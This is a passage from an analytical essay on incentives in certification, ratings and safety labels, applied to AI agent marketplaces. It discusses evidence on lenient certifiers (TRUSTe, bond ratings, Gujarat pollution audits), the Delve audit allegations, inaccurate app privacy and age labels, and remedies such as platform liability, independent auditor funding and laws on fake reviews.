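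Bouvard and Levy, in *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* (2018), argue that a certifier may not want to seem too accurate. A reputation for accuracy attracts good sellers but can drive away bad ones, who also pay fees. Suppose 100 sound developers and 100 doubtful ones would each pay $10,000 for a certificate from a moderately strict auditor. If the auditor became known for catching every fault, the doubtful developers would stop applying, and the auditor would lose half of its $2 million income unless the sound developers agreed to pay twice as much. A certifier concerned about its reputation can therefore become less accurate. Competition reduces this problem when each seller uses only one certifier but can make it worse when sellers collect several certificates.

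### Evidence from a change of payer

Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers. Its competitor Moody's had already made the same switch, so *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a baseline. While it charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

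Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, such as those that would bring in larger fees. Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, because the earlier ones might have been too harsh, but a general correction would have raised the other bonds' ratings too.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report on a randomised trial of auditing they ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent.

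The researchers picked a random group of factories, assigned their auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

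This is the strongest evidence that how a certifier is paid affects its honesty. But the trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Repeat measurements alone might have made auditors more careful, even if the factories had kept paying them.

### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year, and the sites displayed them on pages where customers signed up or paid. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a separate email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's programs to look for spyware.

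| Seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal appeared on 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones, whereas an informative seal would be more common among trustworthy sites. Part of the difference could arise because sites with sign-up forms and downloads buy more seals and also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. When Edelman compared only sites of that kind, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

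TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that all the others had to make changes first. If that failure rate applied to the 924 certified sites, they came from about 1,050 applicants, of which 126 failed. Even if all 126 were untrustworthy, 50 other untrustworthy sites would still have received the seal. A certifier can turn away many bad applicants and still issue a misleading seal if bad sites are especially likely to apply.

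TRUSTe also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor's ratings as the measure. It said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while a certifier like itself would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gave him a possible bias. The stronger objection is that TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict software downloads or the amount of email a site sent, so a site could comply with them and still install advertising software. TRUSTe would then have applied its standard correctly, but customers who read the seal as a general sign of safety would still have been misled.

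TRUSTe said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out had left the programme and that a third was on its list by mistake. In a comment under the reply, Carolyn Hodge wrote that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had drawn attention to them. TRUSTe had reported only two revoked certificates in its first ten years. According to Edelman, it had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change anything. TRUSTe answered that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of the company Gratis Internet.

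The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from zero in 1998, when it had only a few dozen members, to 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. This is consistent with a certifier building a good reputation with its first clients and then relaxing its standards. But Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour, and some of the worst early members may have closed before SiteAdvisor could test them, which would make the early years look cleaner than they were.

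BBBOnline also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, a business association with its own checks, and it examined applicants in more detail. Its sites were more trustworthy than average, but only three were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance. Both certifiers got their income from the sites they certified and charged similar fees, but their results were quite different, so this way of funding certification does not by itself determine how lenient a certifier will be. But BBBOnline, the stricter of the two, built up a backlog, reported only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

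The US Federal Trade Commission eventually fined TRUSTe $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites display its seal without adequate checks, according to *Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024). That is less than $200 a site, while such seals usually cost between $2,500 and $75,000 a year. A certifier that expected a penalty of this size could treat it as a small business expense.

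Lins and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 757 participants. Those sceptical of a seal trusted the website less and felt less protected, and their scepticism grew when the seal or its issuer seemed unreliable. Buyers can therefore punish a bad certifier, and the sites that use it, once they have a reason for doubt. But such doubt may spread slowly, since TRUSTe's members kept paying for years after Edelman's findings first appeared.

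### Certificates for AI companies

A company that sells an AI agent to businesses usually needs a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines its security controls. Many also obtain ISO 27001, the information-security certificate in the opening example, or ISO 42001, a newer standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. All of these mainly cover a company's controls and procedures, so an agent could delete the wrong folder or invent an invoice even if its developer complied with all of them.

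AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, is closer to a product label because it requires tests of the agent itself. The company also offers insurance against agents' failures, which could offset a certifier's usual incentive to be lenient. If a wrongly certified agent is 2 percentage points more likely to cause a $1 million claim, an insurer that bears the loss pays $20,000 more on average. That is twice the $10,000 audit fee, so leniency would lose the insurer money. This deterrent disappears if another insurer carries the risk, and it doesn't apply to harms that the policy excludes.

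Auditors of SOC 2 reports are supposed to be independent of whoever put the security controls in place. In March 2026, an anonymous group of customers accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of breaking this rule. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers invented evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and used audit firms that approved whatever they received. The group worked partly from a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports. It claims that Delve's customers included AI companies such as Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps.

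Delve denies the allegations and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. Templates could well explain identical headings and test descriptions, but not the more serious allegation that conclusions existed before an auditor had seen the customer's evidence. Some customers, including Lovable, said they were moving to competitors. The start-up investor Y Combinator has also parted ways with Delve, according to *The Delve Scandal* by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services and may benefit from the affair.

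In the group's account of buying from Delve, the first offer for a SOC 2 report was $15,000, which soon fell to $13,000. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour security test. The customer also recalls hearing that no Delve client had ever failed an audit. A failure rate of zero attracts companies that pay for certificates, but a buyer of AI software would want to know that rate.

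An intermediary like Delve can also make auditors more dependent on it for business. The group claims that two audit firms handled over 99 percent of Delve's customers in the preceding six months. Suppose an audit firm gets 300 customers from one platform and charges each $2,000. If it fails one customer, it risks losing $2,000. But if it gets a reputation for being difficult, the platform could send all 300 elsewhere, and the firm would lose $600,000. Rating agencies faced a similar risk because a few banks arranged most mortgage deals.

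The allegations are unproven, and one company's conduct can't show how common false certificates are. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if some certificates are flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. That would give buyers a reason to check the evidence behind a certificate, but a small firm choosing an invoice agent has little chance of spotting an invented board meeting.

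*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper audits of the largest AI developers, with access to unpublished information about their systems and decisions. Developers that grant such access currently have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The paper treats "auditee pays", its name for issuer-pays, as a threat to independence. It argues for stopping companies from shopping for favourable auditors and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but their concern about payment goes against the interests of any auditor that prefers the current arrangement.

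Brundage and colleagues also warn that AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Yet a SOC 2 report is normally used for about a year.

### Privacy labels

Apple introduced privacy labels in 2020 and Google data-safety labels in 2022. Developers fill in these labels to tell users what data an app collects, and they have an incentive to leave things out. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data.

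The labels are often wrong. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) cites an analysis of 5,102 iPhone apps in which 67 percent of the labels were inconsistent with what the app did. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps that found misreporting in 81 percent. Both analyses involved running at least some of the apps to observe their behaviour, which makes them better evidence than a comparison of two documents by the same developer.

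Silva and colleagues compared labels with privacy policies and found discrepancies in 53 percent of 7,770 popular games and 61 percent of 1,711 other apps. They also searched the games' code for places where it could request sensitive data, such as location or financial details. The privacy policies covered 66.8 percent of these possible requests, and the labels only 36.4 percent. Some of that code may never run, so the labels' true coverage could be higher. But the same uncertainty applies to the policies, which covered far more of the requests. This suggests that the short labels omit information that developers disclose in their policies.

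*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of 6,051 Android apps had at least one mismatch between policy and label. Small errors in the method could inflate this figure, because the researchers used a language model to read the policies and made up to 28 comparisons per app. If the model were wrong in 5 percent of comparisons, at random, about three-quarters of perfectly labelled apps would appear to have a mismatch. The finding that about a third of individual disclosures disagreed is more informative. Most of those disagreements were omissions from the label.

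Omissions help sales, but developers may also make them by accident. Many apps contain code from advertising or analytics companies, and a developer may not know everything it collects. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) suggests this explanation for apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset, where 63 percent of label violations were complete omissions, often of routine items such as diagnostic data. Google's abstract definitions also confuse developers, according to research cited by Silva and colleagues. Six of the 49 apps examined in *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) are harder to excuse, because they declared to Apple that they collected no data at all when they did.

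*The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) compared 100,000 apps listed in both Apple's and Google's stores and found that 22 percent were labeled as collecting data in one store and no data in the other. The developer of the video editor KineMaster, for example, declared on Google's store that the app collected no data and on Apple's that it collected users' location. Of the inconsistent apps, 58 percent were labeled as collecting data only on Apple's store and 42 percent only on Google's. Some of these differences may be accurate, since an app can behave differently on different phones. But a developer who set out to deceive would presumably deny collecting data in both stores, so carelessness probably accounts for many of these cases.

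### Age ratings of "nudify" and companion apps

According to *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025), Google Play automatically turns the developer's questionnaire into an age rating, while Apple reviews apps by hand, which should make Apple's ratings more accurate. But *QwenSafe* (2026), which used an AI model to examine apps' content, found 21 apps rated 4+, Apple's lowest rating, that showed material their developers had not declared, such as suggestive themes.

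The most serious errors concern "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Apple and Google ban such content. In January 2026, *Broken Promises*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could undress women in photos, including 38 that were on both. The group tested the apps with AI-generated pictures of fictional people. According to estimates it obtained from the analytics firm AppMagic, the apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had generated $117 million in revenue.

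Several had ratings suitable for children, and the same app often had a different rating in each store.

| App | Google Play | Apple App Store |
|---|---|---|
| DreamFace | 13 and up | 9 and up |
| Collart | All ages | 12 and up |
| RemakeFace | All ages | 17 and up |
| Swapify | Everyone | 12 and up |

Official age-rating standards vary, so two different ratings can both be right. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (2023) found inconsistent age ratings for 19 percent of 9,453 apps across five rating authorities. But an app that produces nude videos on request is unsuitable for a nine-year-old by any of these standards. The developers may have answered the questionnaire with their apps' intended use in mind. Some told the watchdog that they had never meant their apps to undress anyone, and at least one released a fix the same day.

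Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. In April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project searched the stores again for its follow-up report, *Dangerous by Design*, using terms such as "undress" and "face swap". It found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's results and 20 of 49 in Google's could produce nude or scantily clad images of women. Across the investigation, 31 nudify apps were rated suitable for minors. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown were able to make fake nudes with 109 of 155 face-swap apps.

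The searches also returned AI companion apps, which let users chat with an invented friend or partner. Talkie, rated 13 and up on Google Play, refused to undress a woman in a photo but put her in a red bikini. Another app, advertised as an uncensored chatbot, produced a topless image, and its developer later raised the age rating from 16 to 18. The watchdog tested how these apps handled pictures but did not test conversations with the companions.

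Google replied that the International Age Rating Coalition, an outside body, sets the ratings on Google Play. Apple declined to comment. Google's reply is accurate but incomplete, because the coalition relies on the developer's answers and Google decides whether to display the app.

### The closest test of the commission argument

These apps come closer than anything on ClawHub to what critics of commissions describe, because they are AI products with flattering safety labels on stores that take up to 30 percent of their sales. At that rate, Apple and Google would have earned at most $35 million of the $117 million. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that accused the stores of profiting from deepfake abuse and asked state attorneys general to take legal action.

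A store can earn money from a mislabelled app without that money having caused the error. Suppose the low age ratings increased the apps' revenue by a tenth, or $11.7 million. The stores would have received up to $3.5 million of this, and at least $8.2 million would have gone to the developers, who wrote the answers behind the ratings. The stores may be at fault for checking so little, but a store that charged no commission could also save money by checking little. The stores also sell search advertising. In three of the watchdog's searches on Apple's store, an advertisement for a nudify app was the first result, so Apple would have earned something from these apps even without a commission.

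Comparing the two stores doesn't isolate the commission's effect either, because both take a similar share. The differences between their ratings of DreamFace or RemakeFace must have another cause, such as the questionnaire or the review process. Within Google Play, there is weak evidence against the commission argument. Silva and colleagues found fewer discrepancies in games' privacy labels than in those of other apps, although games tend to rely more on in-app purchases, which can incur the commission. The evidence is weak because games also collect different data.

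Apple's discount for small developers offers a better test. Where the long-standing rates apply, Apple's share of sales doubles when a developer's yearly proceeds pass $1 million. A researcher could compare apps from developers just below and just above that limit, who are otherwise much alike. Those above it keep slightly less of each sale, so they have slightly less to gain from a false label. If errors became more common above the limit, or Apple took longer to correct them, the commission would be a plausible cause. The researcher would need good estimates of each developer's income and would have to allow for developers who hold back sales to keep the discount.

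## Remedies and the incentive each one changes

Most proposed remedies target incentives other than the commission, such as what a marketplace loses when a listing does harm, what buyers can see, and what it costs to fake a rating. This is because cutting a marketplace's commission would not change who pays the auditor, who fills in the age-rating form or how well a free registry scans its skills.

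### Making the marketplace pay for harm

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model when a marketplace should compensate buyers for harm its sellers cause. In their model, some sellers are safe and others harmful, and the marketplace can't tell them apart without checking. It can raise its fee or pay for checks that catch some of the harmful sellers.

Suppose an agent does work worth $40. A safe version costs its developer $10 to run and causes 1 percent of buyers a $1,000 loss. An unsafe version costs nothing to run but causes 10 percent of buyers that loss. The unsafe version causes an average loss of $100 per buyer while doing $40 worth of work, so the market is better off without it. If developers had to pay for the full loss, nobody would sell the unsafe version, and making the marketplace liable would add nothing.

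Many developers can't pay for the losses their products cause, or nobody can find them. The safe and unsafe versions of a product are equally profitable when the developer pays $10 / (0.10 − 0.01), or about $111, for each loss. If developers pay more than that, a higher marketplace fee drives out unsafe developers first. If they pay less, it drives out safe developers first, and the marketplace has to rely on checks.

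When developers pay nothing, the best amount for the marketplace to pay depends on how much of the harm buyers consider before buying and whether buyers can see how carefully the marketplace checks. The table applies Hua and Spier's formulas to the example, assuming a tenth of developers are unsafe.

| Share of the harm that buyers consider | Best payment per $1,000 loss if buyers can see the checking | If they can't see it |
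|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $900 |
| Half | $800 | about $890 |
| All | $0 | about $880 |

Buyers who see careless checking and care about the harm will pay less for everything on the marketplace, so carelessness costs it money even without liability. If buyers can't see the checking, a marketplace can cut it without losing sales. Liability then replaces lost revenue as the penalty for carelessness. It also covers harm that buyers ignore because it falls on other people, such as a buyer's clients.

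The payments are below $1,000 because the model counts an unsafe developer's profit as a benefit to society, which means a fully liable marketplace would check too much. Few regulators would count a password thief's profit as a benefit, and leaving it out strengthens the case for full liability. Hua and Spier also find that the best payment is the same or higher when checks block some safe sellers by mistake, as the scanners on skill registries often would.

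This remedy's main weakness is that victims have to sue, so liability works worst for hidden harms. In the basic model, every victim sues at no cost. If only one victim in 20 finds out which agent leaked the data, a $900 payment averages $45 per loss, and a court would have to award $18,000 in each proven case to have the same effect as $900 paid for every loss.

Liability could also push commissions up. If the marketplace owed $900 per loss, even a safe agent would cost it $9 per sale on average, while a 15 percent commission brings in $6. The marketplace would need a 22.5 percent commission to break even, before paying for any checks. A free registry would have no sales income to cover the payments and might close.

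Sellers may also take less care if someone else pays for the harm. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models sellers who can invest in safety and finds that shifting liability to the platform reduces that investment. Compulsory platform liability can leave consumers better or worse off. It is more likely to help them where platforms compete, and less likely where the platform also sells its own products, as several AI companies do.

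American courts have made Amazon liable for some goods sold by others. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), a California appeal court held in 2020 that Amazon could be liable for a defective laptop battery without proof of carelessness, which is known as strict liability. A second decision in 2021 extended this to sales in which Amazon was "instrumental". Both cases concerned physical goods, so it is uncertain whether the same reasoning applies to software. US law also gives platforms broad immunity for digital content that their users create.

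### Paying auditors from another source

If a common fund pays auditors regardless of what they find, they gain nothing by lying, and even a small risk to their reputation should keep them honest. The best evidence for this is the Gujarat trial, which also assigned auditors at random and repeated some of their measurements.

The fund alone gives auditors no reason to work hard, because one who barely looks at the agent earns the same fee. Somebody has to repeat some of the audits, and repeating one in ten would add about $1,000 to the average cost of a $10,000 audit. The fund also needs an independent manager, since a marketplace that chose the auditors could favour lenient ones. The law required audits of Gujarat's factories, whereas a developer who dislikes a strict marketplace can move to another.

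Random assignment also stops developers from shopping around, which in the earlier example of three auditors would cut the chance of a false pass from 27 to 10 percent. But it may assign a cloud security specialist to examine a voice assistant. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and groups of auditors where no single firm has all the expertise. They also propose waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and a non-profit body to oversee the auditors.

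An insurer that pays for an agent's failures has a reason to certify strictly, and its premium could serve as a label. An agent with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $100,000 claim should cost at least $2,000 a year to insure, and one with a 0.2 percent chance only $200. But a leak that nobody discovers produces no claim, so the premium would understate hidden risks. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, whether they approve or reject them.

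### Error rates, scan dates and activity records

A marketplace could publish its badge's false-positive rate, so that buyers could see how well the marketplace checks. In the liability example, this would move buyers from the last column of the table to the middle one, where those who consider all of the harm don't need liability to protect them.

Measuring the share of harmful skills that get the badge is expensive. Estimating a share of around 30 percent to within 5 points requires about 320 skills known to be harmful. If a tenth of skills are harmful, specialists would have to review about 3,200 to find that many, which would cost $96,000 at $30 per review. An outside tester could instead submit 320 harmful skills built for the purpose and count how many get the badge. That would be cheaper, but it would underestimate the share if real criminals hide their code better than the tester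 does. Criminals could also use detailed results to choose the marketplace with the weakest scanner.

Printing the scan date and version next to the result takes almost no effort. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that audit findings on AI companies expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If badges expired with each update, Urban VPN could not have kept an old approval on new code. But this rule would also penalize developers for fixing security flaws, unless the marketplace rescanned updates within hours.

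Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, imagines a finance team whose invoice add-on forwards a confidential attachment. The team learns of it only when a supplier calls, and nobody can establish which add-on ran or what it sent. He proposes six duties for marketplaces:

- verify who published each add-on and track its versions
- state in plain language what it can access
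- restrict risky actions by default
- give users a readable history of what ran and what it changed
- be able to switch an add-on off everywhere
- remove abusive add-ons within a stated time and notify the people affected

The activity history could improve labels the most, because it would let customers see and complain about some harm that is now hidden. But few individuals would read it, and it would create a new store of sensitive information that the marketplace or the customer would have to protect.

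Bouzoukas proposes that marketplaces publish the share of add-ons with verified publishers and clear access statements, and how long they typically take to disable a malicious one. He accepts that companies can game these figures and wants independent reviewers to check them against the underlying records. Neither figure measures how often a label is wrong. A criminal with a registered company could pass the publisher check, and a marketplace that never looked for malware could report a fast response to the few cases it heard about. He makes the proposal in an opinion article, which includes no trial or cost estimate.

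### Proof of purchase

Requiring a purchase before a rating makes fake reviews more expensive. Suppose the invoice agent has 100 ratings that average 4.0, and its developer wants to raise the average to 4.5 by adding 100 fake five-star ratings. In a registry that accepts feedback from anyone, they would cost a few dollars at most. If every reviewer must first buy the $40 agent, the developer can secretly refund the buyers but still pays the commission, which comes to $600 at 15 percent or $120 at 3 percent.

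Requiring proof of download adds almost nothing to the cost of a fake rating on a free listing. Free registries could accept ratings only from accounts that have used a skill for several weeks, but a script can imitate that use. The requirement also prevents some honest users from leaving ratings, such as an employee whose company bought the agent.

### Measured performance

A marketplace that handles the traffic can measure performance without relying on opinions, as OpenRouter does with uptime and speed and Apify does with successful runs. This adds little cost because the data already passes through their systems. OpenRouter charges its fee on credit purchases, so it has little direct reason to favor one supplier over another that charges the same price.

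Companies will improve whatever the marketplace measures, which may not be what buyers need. A supplier ranked on speed could switch to a smaller, less accurate model. An invoice agent that finishes every run but mismatches one invoice in ten could show a success rate of 100 percent. To catch such errors, the marketplace would have to give the agent test invoices with known answers and change them often enough that developers couldn't prepare for them.

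An agent with no failures in 50 runs could still fail about 6 percent of the time, so a new listing's perfect score deserves little trust. The marketplace also can't measure agents that run on a developer's own servers unless requests pass through the marketplace.

### Rating scales with words

Star ratings inflate partly because five stars has come to mean "acceptable". Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested scales that make inflation harder. For 90 days in 2018, the freelance site that Filippas and colleagues studied added a question to its feedback form and randomly varied the wording. Some clients gave 0 to 5 stars. Others compared the freelancer with people they had hired before, from "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired". The remaining clients chose from adjectives or from comparisons with what they had expected.

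On the numeric scale, 80.6 percent of answers were the top mark, compared with at most 35.8 percent on the worded scales. The top worded mark also predicted rehiring better. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired later rehired that person at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for those who gave five stars.

Garg and Johari suggest that people feel dishonest when they call ordinary work the best they have ever had, but not when they give it five stars. In the model by Filippas and colleagues, that discomfort would raise the value an employer places on being honest. Telling clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score made almost no difference, which is some evidence that the wording matters more than sympathy for the freelancer, although clients may not have believed the promise.

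Average scores did not rise noticeably during the trial. But clients who gave many ratings became more generous, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. The trial kept the new answers private, so freelancers had little reason to ask for top marks. Private scores on the same site had begun to rise in 2015, when the site announced that it would publish them, and scores on the worded scales might rise too once they affected anyone's income.

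The new question may have discouraged some clients from submitting feedback. About 95 percent of clients who weren't asked it submitted feedback, compared with 89 to 90 percent of those who saw any version, though these counts might leave out clients who skipped only that question. The comparison scale also requires experienced buyers, and the trial excluded anyone who had completed fewer than two jobs. Someone using an invoice agent for the first time could more easily answer a concrete question, such as how many invoices they had to correct. Changing the wording doesn't help customers rate safety if they haven't seen the harm.

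### What the law covers

The US FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in effect since October 21, 2024, bans fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and undisclosed reviews by company insiders. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), which reproduces the rule. The ban on buying or procuring fake reviews doesn't apply to reviews that a company merely hosts, so a marketplace is not automatically responsible for its sellers' fake reviews.

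One provision of the FTC rule comes close to covering badges. It bars a business from presenting a reviewing body it controls as independent if that body covers the business's own products. The FTC gives the example of trampoline sellers who ran websites with supposedly unbiased ratings and certifications. An AI company that sold its own agents beside other developers' might break this rule if it presented its in-house ratings as independent, but it would not if it openly awarded the badge itself.

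Enforcement began slowly. According to DLA Piper (2025), by December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave. It had sent ten warning letters and had withdrawn an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate reviews. In 2026 the federal government and Illinois sued a home-repair business under the rule, in a *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief*. The FTC accuses the business of inventing five-star reviews to dilute customers' one-star reviews. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with TruHeight over allegations of rewards for five-star reviews and fake reviews by employees.

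The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* requires more of marketplaces. Since April 6, 2025, anyone who publishes consumer reviews has had to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to prevent and remove fake ones. The duty extends to information derived from reviews, which should include star averages. The Act also bans traders from displaying a trust mark without authorisation and from claiming an approval without complying with its terms. The second ban could apply to a developer who keeps a badge after changing an agent in a way that breaks the badge's conditions.

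The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90 percent of which made changes (Taylor Wessing, 2026). In March 2026 it opened its first formal cases on fake reviews under the Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's global turnover (TLT, *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*). One case concerns whether the funeral company Dignity had staff write positive reviews, according to BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews*. Another concerns whether Pasta Evangelists offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. Across all consumer issues, the CMA had opened 20 investigations by October 2026 and had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April (Cochrane, *Direct consumer enforcement*, 2026).

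The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly bans fake reviews and unauthorised trust marks. It also forbids traders from saying that reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce the directive.

None of these specific bans clearly covers an honest but lax badge. A marketplace that runs a weak scan and awards its own "verified safe" badge hasn't faked a review and doesn't need anyone else's authorisation. Broader rules might apply, since the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence. In a statement on the launch of Meta's personal agent Muse, the CMA (2026) wrote that what consumers are told about such products must be clear and must not mislead or omit key information. A "verified safe" badge could well mislead if the scan misses a third of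 harmful skills, while a badge that says "no threats found on November 3" probably would not.

The FTC can also act against deception in general, as it did with TRUSTe, but deception is harder to prove when a company ran the checks it described. The UK and EU rules protect consumers, so they generally would not help a firm that bought an invoice agent.

### The case against strict rules

A fixed audit fee burdens small developers most. After a 15 percent commission, an invoice agent with 50 subscribers at $40 a month brings in $20,400 a year, and a $10,000 audit would cost almost half of that. With 5,000 subscribers, the same audit would cost about 0.5 percent of revenue. A marketplace that required the audit would protect established developers from new competitors, including those with better products.

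An entry fee has the same problem. Hua and Spier note that a non-refundable application fee can deter harmful sellers when combined with some checking. In the earlier example, a developer who expects 1,000 sales would make $30,000 from the safe agent and $40,000 from the unsafe one if buyers ignored the risk. If checks catch 30 percent of unsafe agents before they sell anything, the average profit from the unsafe one falls to $28,000. Replacing the commission with a $29,000 entry fee would keep out unsafe developers of that size and leave the safe developer $1,000. But it would also exclude a safe developer who expected 900 sales and a profit of $27,000.

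Businesses often exaggerate compliance costs, and regulators may underestimate them. When the FTC proposed its reviews rule, an advertising trade association disputed the agency's claim that compliance would cost little. The association's evidence included a survey answered by 18 unnamed members. The presiding officer concluded that the evidence could not show whether the costs would be minimal. The FTC adopted the rule, arguing that honest businesses would pay little.

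Stricter labels don't necessarily reduce entry if they are optional. eBay's stricter badge attracted more new sellers, both excellent and weak, so an optional badge protects only buyers who look for it. A compulsory standard protects all buyers, but gives whoever sets it power over competitors. Bouzoukas acknowledges that minimum standards can shield incumbents if compliance turns into a proprietary badge. He argues that small marketplaces can carry out his six duties and that outsiders can verify compliance without special access.

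Matching the requirements to what an agent can do would lower the cost. A skill that only formats dates could need a verified publisher and an automatic scan, while one that reads email and sends files could need an independent audit. Developers would then have a reason to ask for less access, which would make their products safer. The marketplace would have to enforce those limits while the skill runs. Otherwise, a developer could pass the automatic scan and add email access later.
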